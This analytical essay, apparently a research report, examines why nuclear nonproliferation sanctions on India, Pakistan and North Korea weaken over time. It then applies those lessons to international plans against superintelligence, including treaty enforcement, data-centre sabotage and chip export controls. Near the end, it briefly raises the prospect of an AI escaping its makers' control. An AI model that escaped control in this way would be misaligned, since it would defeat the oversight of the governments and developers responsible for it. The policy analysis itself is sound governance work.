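A bomb is harder to undo than a land seizure in most respects, because an army can withdraw from a province, but a country keeps its know-how and has already paid for its programme. Before building a weapon, a government weighs the full cost of the project plus the expected sanctions. Afterwards it weighs only the sanctions and the upkeep, so a penalty that would have stopped it earlier may no longer be enough. A finished weapon also makes military action against its owner much more dangerous. Reversal is still possible, as South Africa showed when it gave up its weapons.

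Proliferators can also advance in small steps, like the states that seize small areas. Altman and Miller compare where a sender might draw its line, such as at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and ask how a proliferator could exploit each line to advance with little punishment. Pakistan did this under the Pressler Amendment, which drew the line at possessing a nuclear explosive device. Rydell recounts that Pakistani officials distinguished between having the parts of a device and having the device. The 1994 law he helped draft was the first American law to define "nuclear explosive device", and it punished transferring bomb components or designs as severely as transferring a whole weapon.

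The exact moment when the chance falls is therefore uncertain. India and Pakistan could probably build bombs years before the 1998 tests, so the period in the table's first column may have ended long before the sanctions began.

### Who pays for the warning

Punishing a proliferator is a collective-action problem, because the warning to future proliferators benefits every state that would rather not have more nuclear neighbours, while the sender alone bears the losses from sanctions. Suppose that nine other governments each value the warning in the third column at 10 points. Keeping the sanctions would then bring the ten countries a total benefit of 120 points, against a loss of 70 for the sender. The sender still lifts them because it counts only its own benefit of 30, and each of the others hopes that somebody else will do the punishing.

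States can sometimes solve such problems because they deal with each other repeatedly. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which agreement to make, and then each of them is tempted to cheat on it. In the version where two equally powerful states split the benefits evenly, and each stops cooperating for good once it catches the other cheating, the agreement holds if

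r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) ÷ (a − z)].

Here r is the rate at which states discount the future, Δ is the time needed to detect cheating and respond, a is the yearly gain from cheating, c is the yearly loss after cooperation collapses, and z is the yearly benefit of cooperating, which is one half in an even split. With an invented discount rate of 10 per cent, a gain from cheating of 2 and a loss of 0.5, the agreement survives if states detect cheating and respond within about five years. If the gain doubles to 4, they must do so within two and a half years.

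The biggest change in North Korea's case was that Russia, short of shells, had more to gain from breaking sanctions. Slow detection was probably not the main problem, because investigators identified North Korean missiles in Ukraine within months.

Fearon's remedy is also a poor fit for sanctions. A country can punish cheating on a trade agreement by raising its own tariffs, but a member of a sanctions coalition that responds to cheating by dropping its own sanctions mainly helps the target.

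Fearon also finds that when states care a lot about the future, agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach, because a better bargain is worth more over many years and each side holds out for it. A government negotiating over its nuclear weapons expects to live with the result for decades, which makes long deadlocks likely even if both sides would prefer a deal.

### Other suppliers take the trade

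When a country imposing sanctions stops selling to its target, another supplier can usually replace it. The target then suffers less, so it is less likely to reverse course, and the sanctioning country loses more, because its exporters may not get their customers back.

The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how quickly a sanctions coalition can break down. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the other main exporters, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, promised not to take advantage of it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) describes how, within days, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price and Argentina left the coalition. In April Argentina signed a five-year contract. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and the Soviet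 Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

Drezner calls this backsliding and distinguishes it from smuggling by private firms, which can defeat sanctions that every government still supports. During the UN embargo on Yugoslavia in the 1990s, more than a thousand loaded lorries reportedly crossed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Governments may also deliberately overlook violations. In the formal model in *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014), governments that impose sanctions have a reason to be lenient with their own companies, since strict enforcement causes those companies to lose business to foreign competitors.

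Surprisingly, the studies that Drezner reviewed found that cooperation among the countries imposing sanctions had either no relationship with success or a negative one. He tested whether this was because coalitions form around the most stubborn disputes, and concluded that poor enforcement was the better explanation. A target that expects a coalition to break up has good reason to wait. Coalitions did help when an international organisation supported them. However, only ten of the 110 episodes in his table involved significant cooperation, so the conclusion rests on few cases.

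### Friends and rivals

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that senders also sanction rivals more readily than allies, even though allies concede more, because both sides of a dispute think about future ones. A target that expects more disputes with the sender resists, because conceding now would weaken its leverage and its reputation for toughness. A target that expects few mostly weighs the harm from the sanctions against what it would lose by giving way.

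Drezner's nuclear example compares the two Koreas. In the mid-1970s the United States got South Korea, its ally, to abandon a weapons programme by quietly threatening economic penalties. In the early 1990s it considered sanctions against North Korea that would have hurt about as much, but it won a freeze only by offering benefits. Drezner found a similar pattern in Russia's dealings with the other former Soviet republics, where Russia's allies made far more concessions than its adversaries did.

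In terms of the inequality, the sender has little to gain from cooperating with a rival and little chance of achieving reversal, so the sanctions last but achieve little. With a friend, the gains from cooperation are large and reversal is more likely, so the sender hesitates to impose sanctions and wants to end them quickly. The sanctions that last longest may therefore be the least likely to work, so how long they last is poor evidence of their value.

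Drezner admits that his model takes the expectation of conflict as given, and that countries that are neither allies nor rivals are hard to classify. India in 1998 was one of those countries. The model also explains little about relationships that change during the sanctions, as happened between the United States and India and between Russia and North Korea.

### Ways to bind a sender

A government that knows its resolve will fade can try to remove its own discretion over sanctions in advance. One method is an automatic law such as the Glenn Amendment, which came without a waiver. Congress may have intended the penalties to be hard to lift. According to a Senate committee staff memo of November 1991, quoted by Rydell, an early version of the 1994 bill allowed only a joint resolution or another law to lift them after a short delay. At least some of the drafters therefore knew how hard the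 penalties would be to remove.

Supporters of automatic sanctions laws compare them to a game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win. Drezner replies in his book that the president usually keeps control, because most of these laws contain waivers and let officials judge whether a country has broken the rules. President Clinton complained that automatic sanctions put officials under great pressure "to fudge an evaluation of the facts". The yearly certifications that Pakistan had no device are a likely example. Officials could not deny a nuclear explosion that seismographs had recorded, so the Glenn Amendment left Clinton unusually little discretion. But Congress could still change the law, and it passed the first exemption within seven weeks of Pakistan's last test.

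A joint commitment spreads the decision over many governments. Drezner's article gives three ways an international organisation can hold a coalition together. It can channel payments to the members that suffer most, such as those Jordan and Turkey received during the sanctions on Iraq. It can reassure each member that the others are standing firm. It can also give leaders an excuse to resist lobbies at home, which Japanese leaders wanted before they would confront North Korea in 1994. Threatening members that leave is less promising, because the threat is itself time-inconsistent. Once a member has left, the remaining members lose more trade by punishing it.

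The third method is to let sanctions end only by vote. Any government that wants to end them must then win a majority or avoid a veto, while those that want to keep them need do nothing. This is why the UN bans on North Korea have outlasted the mandate of their monitors. This default keeps a sanction legally in force, but it doesn't make customs officers search lorries.

### Punishments that nobody can lift

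All three devices make it harder to reward a target that complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that for coercion to work, a sender must credibly promise both to punish defiance and to hold back if the target complies. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the tension between these promises the assurance dilemma. According to *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University's summary of his book, the more convincing a threat is, the less a target believes that compliance will save it. Pauly finds that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time.

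Nicholas Miller, Altman's co-author on red lines, applies the point to nuclear weapons in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but crippling sanctions remained. North Korea froze its plutonium programme from 1994, and the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised in return, though North Korea also started enriching uranium in secret. In 2018 the Trump administration reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that it was complying with the nuclear agreement. Libya got sanctions relief after it gave up its programme in 2003, but NATO helped to overthrow its government eight years later, so its case is more about security guarantees than sanctions.

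The objection is strong where a bargain is possible. A permanent penalty might make the warning in the invented table worth more, but it would push the chance of reversal towards zero. The sender would lose at most 5 points from this just after a test, so it might accept the trade, but before a test it would lose up to 40. A sender should therefore make clear that sanctions will follow a test and that a state which stops short will escape them. But rigid demands do not always fail. Most governments kept their sanctions on South Africa until it had dismantled apartheid entirely, although its concessions had begun in 1989.

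Congress partly addressed this problem by attaching a condition to the 1999 waivers, under which another test would bring the sanctions back. This gives the target a reason not to test again, since it would lose the relief. But after another test, Congress could still vote for another exemption.

### The model and the three cases

India's case supports the explanations based on the sender's losses and the gains from cooperation, since American exporters feared losing the Indian market and Washington came to want India as a partner against China. Pakistan is the clearest case of a shared enemy weakening sanctions, because the United States set its penalties aside during both Afghan wars. North Korea's case supports the explanation based on the collective-action problem, since Russia breaks the UN bans, and the one based on the power of a default, since the bans remain law.

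## Statistical studies of whether the threat of sanctions deters

India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs despite the risk of punishment. To find out whether that risk stopped other governments, researchers have to compare many countries over many years, including countries that never started a weapons programme.

The main statistical study of whether the threat of sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons is Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argued that American sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way, but that the threat of them has kept other states from starting one.

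### How a policy can succeed while every visible case fails

In an invented example, twenty governments want a bomb, and each values it at 30 points. Twelve of them depend on a powerful state for trade, aid and protection, and that state's sanctions would do each of them 50 points of harm. The other eight have few ties to that state, so the same sanctions would do each of them only 5 points of harm.

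| | Twelve dependent states | Eight insulated states |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bomb | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of sanctions | 50 | 5 |
| Without a threat | All 12 start a programme | All 8 start a programme |
| With a threat that they believe | None starts | All 8 start |
| States under sanctions | 0 | 8 |
| Programmes that sanctions then stop | None to stop | 0 of 8 |

The threat of sanctions has cut the number of programmes from twenty to eight, but a count of only the sanctions in force shows eight failures and no successes. The eight insulated states had already allowed for sanctions when they decided to go ahead, so they learn nothing new when the penalties are imposed.

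Sanctions can still stop a programme if a government has misjudged them. Suppose two of the twelve dependent states do not believe the threat and start programmes, then stop when they are sanctioned. Sanctions would then have succeeded in two cases out of ten, which still badly understates what the threat achieved.

The same record could appear even if the threat did nothing. If the twelve dependent states had never wanted a bomb, there would still be eight programmes and eight failures. To tell deterrence from lack of interest, a researcher needs data from a period when similar states faced no believable threat.

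### What Miller found

Miller's comparison period ends in the mid-1970s. Until then, the United States had rarely punished proliferators, and governments had little reason to expect sanctions. After India's 1974 explosion, Congress passed laws that required sanctions.

His sample covers countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He measures a state's dependence on the United States by its trade, the economic and military aid it receives and the American troops stationed there. He uses statistical models to test whether dependence made a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and whether this changed after 1976. He finds that dependent states were less likely to seek them once the sanctions laws were in place.

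According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, and neither depended much on the United States. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concluded that the threat of sanctions largely explains the decline.

In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller also lists American sanctions against programmes already under way. They succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 35 per cent, even if the 22 were a random sample. Four scholars review the book, and Miller replies, in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*.

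Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, attributes the successes to surprise. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress had made sanctions likely, and gave them up under American pressure. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down after sanctions from many countries cost them more than they had expected. Fuhrmann lists four countries and Miller counts three successes, so they presumably classify at least one country differently.

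### Other explanations for the decline

A state that hosts American troops has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but it also has less need for a bomb because the troops protect it. The low rate of proliferation among dependent states might therefore reflect their sense of safety as well as their fear of sanctions.

Comparing the years before and after 1976 partly solves this problem, because the United States was already protecting South Korea and Taiwan when they started their programmes. But protection and punishment are hard to separate when one possible punishment is withdrawing American troops. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, adds that Taiwan may have believed the American threats all along and carried on because it expected the United States to abandon it anyway.

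The NPT is a second rival explanation. It came into force in 1970, only six years before Miller's dividing line, so in a sample of 51 years the period after the treaty almost coincides with the period after that line. Fuhrmann points out that the effect the models estimate for American laws may therefore be partly due to the treaty. Miller had accounted for whether each state had ratified it, and found that ratification and dependence each reduced the odds of seeking a bomb. He also replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, with the treaty in force. This is a fair answer, but the evidence for it is limited to four countries over six years.

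Macdonald also asked whether the NSG's export rules help explain why states stopped starting programmes. Miller replied that the rules covered buyers everywhere and that the Soviet Union applied them too, yet the states that stopped were those aligned with the United States. This is his strongest argument against any explanation based on a cause that should have affected all countries alike.

Elsewhere in his reply he weakened it a little by noting that America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980, but that there are no clear cases of European governments doing so since. Several of those buyers were American partners. If they could no longer buy the technology, they would have started fewer programmes even without a threat of sanctions, although American pressure on the sellers helped to close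 the market.

Miller's measure also leaves out the Soviet Union's influence over its own allies. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, argues that the two superpowers restrained their allies together, because each expected the other to arm its allies if it armed its own. In that case, the American sanctions that Miller measured were only half of a joint policy.

There is also little direct evidence of what leaders thought. Miller mostly infers from their actions that they feared sanctions, and he agreed with Macdonald that documents from inside the target governments would have improved the book. Few of those governments have released any.

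### Exceptions during the years of deterrence

The fourth reviewer, Jayita Sarkar, questioned whether the United States had a consistent policy. Carter approved fuel shipments to India after a 1978 law restricted them, and Reagan funded Pakistan's army while Pakistan enriched uranium. The United States also stayed silent about a suspected South African test in 1979 and overlooked the risk from an Iraqi reactor during the Iran–Iraq war. Sarkar asked how a policy could be effective when policymakers so often chose not to apply it.

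Miller answered that the United States still threatened and punished proliferators, including allies, far more often than it had before 1964. But Sarkar's list allows a rough test of the effect of leniency. The United States openly suspended its sanctions on Pakistan from 1981 to 1990, and no government firmly aligned with Washington started a weapons programme in those years. Either the threat can still deter despite some glaring exceptions, or something else held these governments back. Other governments may also have seen Pakistan as a special case, since few could offer the United States a route into Afghanistan.

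### Evidence from after 2000

Miller's sample ends in 2000, before the United States lifted the last of the test sanctions on India and Pakistan and before North Korea tested. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) extends the period to 2012 but covers only states that were already seeking weapons. It compares the policies they faced, including sanctions, military threats and offers of cooperation. Lasting commitments to cooperate did most to make these states cut back their programmes. Coercion sometimes worked, but it carried the greatest risk of speeding a programme up, because a state under pressure may want a bomb more.

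This agrees with the low success rate Miller found for sanctions on existing programmes. It does not test his claim about deterrence, because the comparison excludes states that never sought a weapon. The result for cooperation may also partly reflect selection, since governments are more likely to offer lasting cooperation to states they expect to accept it.

The larger doubt about applying Miller's result today is that countries now depend less on the United States. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) reports that the American share of world output, adjusted for prices, fell from 20 per cent in 1990 to 16 per cent in 2021, while China's rose from 3.2 to 19 per cent. A state under American sanctions can now turn to China more easily. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than it had in 2017 without them.

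Miller later argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian nuclear programmes make states more vulnerable to sanctions, presumably because the programmes need foreign fuel and equipment. But the nuclear industry has changed, and American firms have supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, against nineteen for China and Russia. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to give up uranium enrichment in return for nuclear trade, but had to settle for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions.

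South Korea shows that deterrence can also weaken while dependence stays high. North Korean missiles can now reach American cities, and some South Koreans doubt that the United States would risk an attack on itself to defend them. In the invented example, the value of a bomb to South Korea has risen from 30 towards 50, while the harm from sanctions has stayed the same. In April 2023 the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear matters and to deploy its forces more visibly, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. Anderson and her colleagues describe this as the United States having to offer more for the same restraint.

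### Whether leniency encouraged other states

The waivers of 1998 to 2001 and India's exemption in 2008 could have weakened the threat of sanctions. In the invented example, the twelve dependent states hold back because they expect to lose 50 points from sanctions. If they concluded from the treatment of India and Pakistan that sanctions would last half as long, they would expect to lose only 25 points, less than the bomb is worth, and all twelve would start programmes. A smaller drop, to 35 points for instance, would not change their decisions.

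Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* provides the closest statistical evidence. He starts from the idea that most states will give up nuclear weapons only if enough others do, and that each state has its own threshold. A state that needs 90 per cent of the others to comply will keep its promise while it expects 95 per cent to do so, but break it if newly discovered violations lower its estimate to 85 per cent. Kaplow tested this on violations of the nuclear agreements and found strong support for it, so a record of cheating seems to lead to more cheating.

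Part of the pattern may instead be due to a shared supplier. A.Q. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which could have produced several violations even if no buyer learned from the others.

Kaplow also measured violations, but not how other governments responded to them. By his reasoning, North Korea's bomb should do more damage than India's, because North Korea broke a treaty that India had never joined. His test does not cover leniency towards a state that broke no promise.

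Kaplow's work on which violators get punished is more relevant to leniency. He scored each state on the nuclear agreements it had joined, using a method that political scientists apply to legislators' votes. States with higher scores were punished less often. A calculating government could conclude that it should sign treaties first and build a bomb later. But the selection effect may also contribute to this pattern. States in good standing often depend on the United States, and like South Korea in the 1970s, they may give in to a private threat before anyone imposes sanctions.

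Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the leniency of 1998 to 2008 changed other states' behaviour, and there are probably too few cases for such a test. If only two programmes began between 1980 and 2014, the average was about 0.6 per decade. Even if leniency doubled that rate, the chance of seeing no new programme in ten years would fall only from 55 per cent to 31 per cent, and the chance of seeing exactly one would rise only from 33 per cent to 36 per cent.

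The state most likely to have started a nuclear weapons programme in those years is Syria, whose secret reactor Israel bombed in 2007. If Syria counts, the decade produced one new programme. That result is almost equally probable whether leniency doubled the rate of new programmes or had no effect. Syria had little American trade or aid to lose, so Miller would not have expected the threat of sanctions to deter it. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, two years after the last waivers.

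The treatment of India and Pakistan may also not have encouraged dependent states. Pakistan, the more dependent of the two, suffered heavily for its 1998 tests. India won its exemption because of its size and market, which most states lack. The 1998 sanctions punished testing, whereas the states in Miller's sample were deciding whether to start a programme, a step that other American laws already penalised.

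### Sanctions that remain after a state complies

By 2019 Miller had come to worry about the opposite problem. Writing for CNAS, he argued that the United States now finds it easy to threaten sanctions but hard to convince a government that it will escape them by holding back. A government is deterred only if

sanctions expected if it builds a bomb − sanctions expected if it does not > value of the bomb.

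For the dependent states in the example, this gap is 50 − 0 = 50, well above 30. If they expect 25 points of sanctions even when they comply, the gap shrinks to 25 and they start programmes. A sender can therefore lose its deterrent if it punishes states too little after a breakout or too much when they comply.

Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran, Miller's cases in the previous section, all suffered after accepting limits on their programmes. This is good evidence that adversaries have reason to distrust American promises. It is weaker evidence that such distrust is now the main threat to deterrence, because all four depended little on the United States, and Miller's own statistics suggest that the threat of sanctions works mainly on highly dependent states. A friendly government probably learns more from Pakistan's experience than from Libya's. Failing to give sanctions relief does the most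 harm where a programme already exists and Washington is trying to bargain it away.

Miller suggested three remedies. Presidents could involve Congress more closely in nuclear agreements, so that the next president or Congress is less likely to undo them. Washington could make relief quick and valuable, for example by offering government export credits to companies that return to the country. It could also put the nuclear issue ahead of its other disputes with the country, even lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons.

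The first remedy, which Miller recommends, did not keep the United States in the nuclear agreement with Iran. A 2015 law gave Congress the chance to reject the agreement, and Congress did not block it, but President Trump abandoned it three years later. Anderson and colleagues regard such reversals as a lasting weakness, because governments will hesitate to give up a weapon for a promise that may last only until the next election.

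## What the three cases suggest about an AI breakthrough

No government has yet punished another for building a forbidden AI, so the nuclear cases are only an analogy. The closest thing to direct evidence is the American controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Those controls withhold a technology from a rival that is still trying to catch up, whereas the Glenn Amendment punished countries that had already tested a nuclear device.

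### What the AI proposals would do, and when

Most people who have drawn up plans against superintelligence want governments to act before anyone has built it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin by spying, and might then secretly corrupt the training data, launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, or in the last resort bomb the data centre. A government that understands this has to assume that others will stop its project before it nears completion.

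Hendrycks and his co-authors propose no penalty for a government whose AI programme survives sabotage. The closest they come is one branch of a diagram about a hypothetical American crash programme. In that branch, the programme outpaces China's, escapes sabotage and stays under control, but falls short of superintelligence. China condemns it as a severe escalation, and the balance of power hardly changes.

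Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such a standoff would be stable. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to escape human control by default. For the standoff to last, rivals would have to be able to see into each other's projects and damage them, so each project's security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. If it did, one government might finish its project, and its rivals would have to decide what to do next.

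*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft of the treaty MIRI proposes. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans anyone from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI. Inspectors would watch any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

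If a member broke the rules, the coalition's council could demand its chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans before taking protective actions. Under this draft, members would therefore impose sanctions while they could still prevent a breakthrough, and could use force if sanctions failed.

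The draft also allows action against the deployment of superintelligence, so members could attack a system that already exists. They would still aim to stop it, and would have to end the action once the coalition certified that the activity had ceased or the builder had given up its chips. A target would at least know what it must do to gain relief. But the enforcement articles do not cover a government that keeps its superintelligence and is too dangerous to attack.

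Scher and colleagues would require a departing member to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its chips, and it would still face protective actions afterwards. They note that UN sanctions did not make North Korea stop its nuclear programme, and suggest ways to make leaving harder. For example, the United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, or members could keep their data centres in third countries that could seize them.

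*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on "compute", the processing power used to train AI, and calls North Korea a "prominent test case" for enforcing the NPT. It concludes that penalties are hard to enforce but that treaties retain some influence even over violators, because some analysts think North Korea keeps a possible return to the NPT as something to bargain with. North Korea's declaration in May 2026 that the treaty would never bind it makes this less likely. For AI, the paper suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to run, making chips switch themselves off, and restricting trade. It treats the case as a test of whether North Korea would comply, but the later years also tested whether the governments punishing North Korea would keep doing so.

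*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026), a workshop paper, considers how members might leave an agreement between China and the NATO countries. Finke assumes the worse case, in which members cannot switch off each other's chips, so a violator mainly loses its reputation. A good reputation is worth most to a country that gains from trading with others, and Finke is unsure whether a country with advanced AI still would. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because a company has built a leading AI data centre in that time. He says that how members should treat a withdrawal they think improper is "beyond the scope" of the paper. The NPT's members have not settled that question for North Korea's withdrawal in more than twenty years.

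So some of these proposals allow action against a finished system, but none examines whether governments would keep punishing a builder that had succeeded. The omission is partly deliberate. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to step in before anyone trains a dangerous system, since afterwards they would have to police every use of it. People who expect superintelligence to kill or dominate everyone also have little reason to plan sanctions against its builder. But a government deciding whether to build such a system will want to know how long the penalties would last, and the proposals that mention sanctions don't address this.

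### Nuclear tests and AI compared

| | Nuclear test | AI breakthrough | Likely effect on a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible event | Seismic stations detect it | No agreed sign | Harder to impose |
| Reversal | A country can dismantle its bombs but keeps the knowledge | A builder can hide copies but needs chips to run them | Partial reversal easier, complete reversal harder |
| What others want from the builder | Its market or its military help | Also the AI itself | Harder to keep in place |
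| Foreign supplies | Useful, but North Korea managed largely without them | Chips from a few companies | Stronger at first |
| Strength of the builder | Much weaker than its main punisher | Probably the United States or China | The three cases offer little guidance |

In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. Even then, some senior American officials did not want to believe the test had happened, according to an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The essay argues that no equivalent of those filters will reveal the first superintelligence, and that people may recognise it only gradually.

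A law like the Glenn Amendment would therefore have no clear trigger. A closer precedent is the Pressler Amendment, which depended on a yearly judgement that presidents kept making in Pakistan's favour. Presidents would be tempted to show the same leniency under a law against possessing superintelligence, particularly if a friendly country had built it.

Governments could instead punish something they can measure, such as the number of calculations used in training. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft treaty requires no monitoring below that amount. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise a builder could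 reach the level of ability that governments want to prevent while staying under the treaty's limit on computation.

Some existing models are over the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Their draft treaty would stop new training on that scale but let people keep using existing AI. The NPT's 1967 cut-off worked in a similar way, and a country behind in AI might well call the new treaty discriminatory, as India called the NPT.

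**Reversal.** A trained AI is a file of numbers, called weights, which its owner can copy and hide, so inspectors could never be sure that a government had deleted every copy. Unlike a stored warhead, which is already a threat, a stored AI does nothing until someone runs it on a large number of chips. By restricting chips, the countries imposing sanctions could therefore limit what a builder did with its AI, even if they could not remove its knowledge of how to build one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to start again.

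This suggests that the chance of at least partial reversal would fall less sharply after an AI breakthrough than after a nuclear test. There are two exceptions. First, a government could keep the weapons it had already designed with the AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all military invention. Second, the AI might escape its makers' control, and a government under sanctions would then be unable to give it up even if it wanted to.

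**What others want from the builder.** No government tried to buy India's warheads in 1998, and the Americans who lobbied for sanctions relief wanted to sell to India and Pakistan. A country with superintelligence, by contrast, would have something that almost everyone wanted to buy, including the citizens and companies of the countries sanctioning it. Even *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists cures for diseases and much faster economic growth among the possible benefits. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every area of thought.) A government that refused to buy would fall behind other countries.

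The gains from renewed cooperation in the sender's inequality would therefore probably be larger than in any of the three nuclear cases, though they might take time to appear. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cited in the Modern War Institute essay, points out that economies took decades to absorb electricity. If AI spreads as slowly, punishers would lose little in the first years, and pressure to lift the sanctions would build gradually.

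**Foreign supplies.** Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium. Governments imposing sanctions would have an advantage with chips, because very few companies can make advanced ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues list other supplies that governments could restrict, including the Dutch firm ASML's machines for printing circuits, the software for designing chips and the updates that keep chips working. A builder cut off from these supplies would feel the effects quickly, as Pakistan did when it lost its IMF loans.

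The pressure would weaken over time, because a builder that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. North Korea similarly mines its own uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves urge the United States to make advanced chips at home so that it doesn't depend on Taiwan. Doing so would also make the country harder to punish.

A builder could also publish the AI's weights. Every country with enough chips could then run the AI, and punishing the builder would achieve little. A.Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology to at least three governments, but each still needed years of work to use it.

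**Strength of the builder.** The cases are a poor guide here, because India, Pakistan and North Korea were all far weaker than the United States, which led the effort to punish them. The most likely builders of superintelligence are the United States and China, and Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Both countries have a veto in the Security Council, so each could block sanctions on itself like those the Security Council imposed on North Korea. The draft treaty has a similar weakness. Its council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, and the United States and China are its first two members, so each could block an inspection of itself.

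The early Cold War offers closer precedents for a breakthrough by a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and four years later the NPT recognised both countries as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty accepted the weapons these great powers already had, but it has never given India, Pakistan or North Korea the same status, although India got most of the trade it wanted.

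The three cases are more useful if a smaller country makes the breakthrough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China alone stopped advancing AI, the next country might reach the frontier in a couple of years. That country would face a coalition of stronger states, as North Korea did in 2017, though the one against North Korea lasted less than five years.

The builder might also be a company. Companies are much easier for governments to punish than states, because they have bank accounts, foreign customers and staff who want to travel. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the example of TD Bank, which the US Treasury fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. But the company's own government would have to agree to the punishment. If it wanted the AI for itself, it could protect the company, and other countries would again be trying to punish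 a state.

### What the chip controls show

The American controls on AI chips have tightened and loosened several times.

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needed a licence to sell China its H20, a chip it had designed to fit the earlier limits | Tighter |
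| May 2025 | The government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | The government agreed to license the H20 again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for 25 per cent | Looser |
| November 2026 | New rule on renting chips to Chinese companies; formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

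The newest rule covers Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries because they cannot import the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says it aims to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, almost 50 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

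The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, the "five additional countries" in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, or the United States may restrict their future supplies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This possible restriction is the closest the rule comes to a punishment, and it would fall on the data centres, not on China.

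These controls cannot show whether a government would keep punishing a country for a breakthrough it had already made. They are meant to slow China down, a goal that does not end with a single event the way deterring a nuclear test does.

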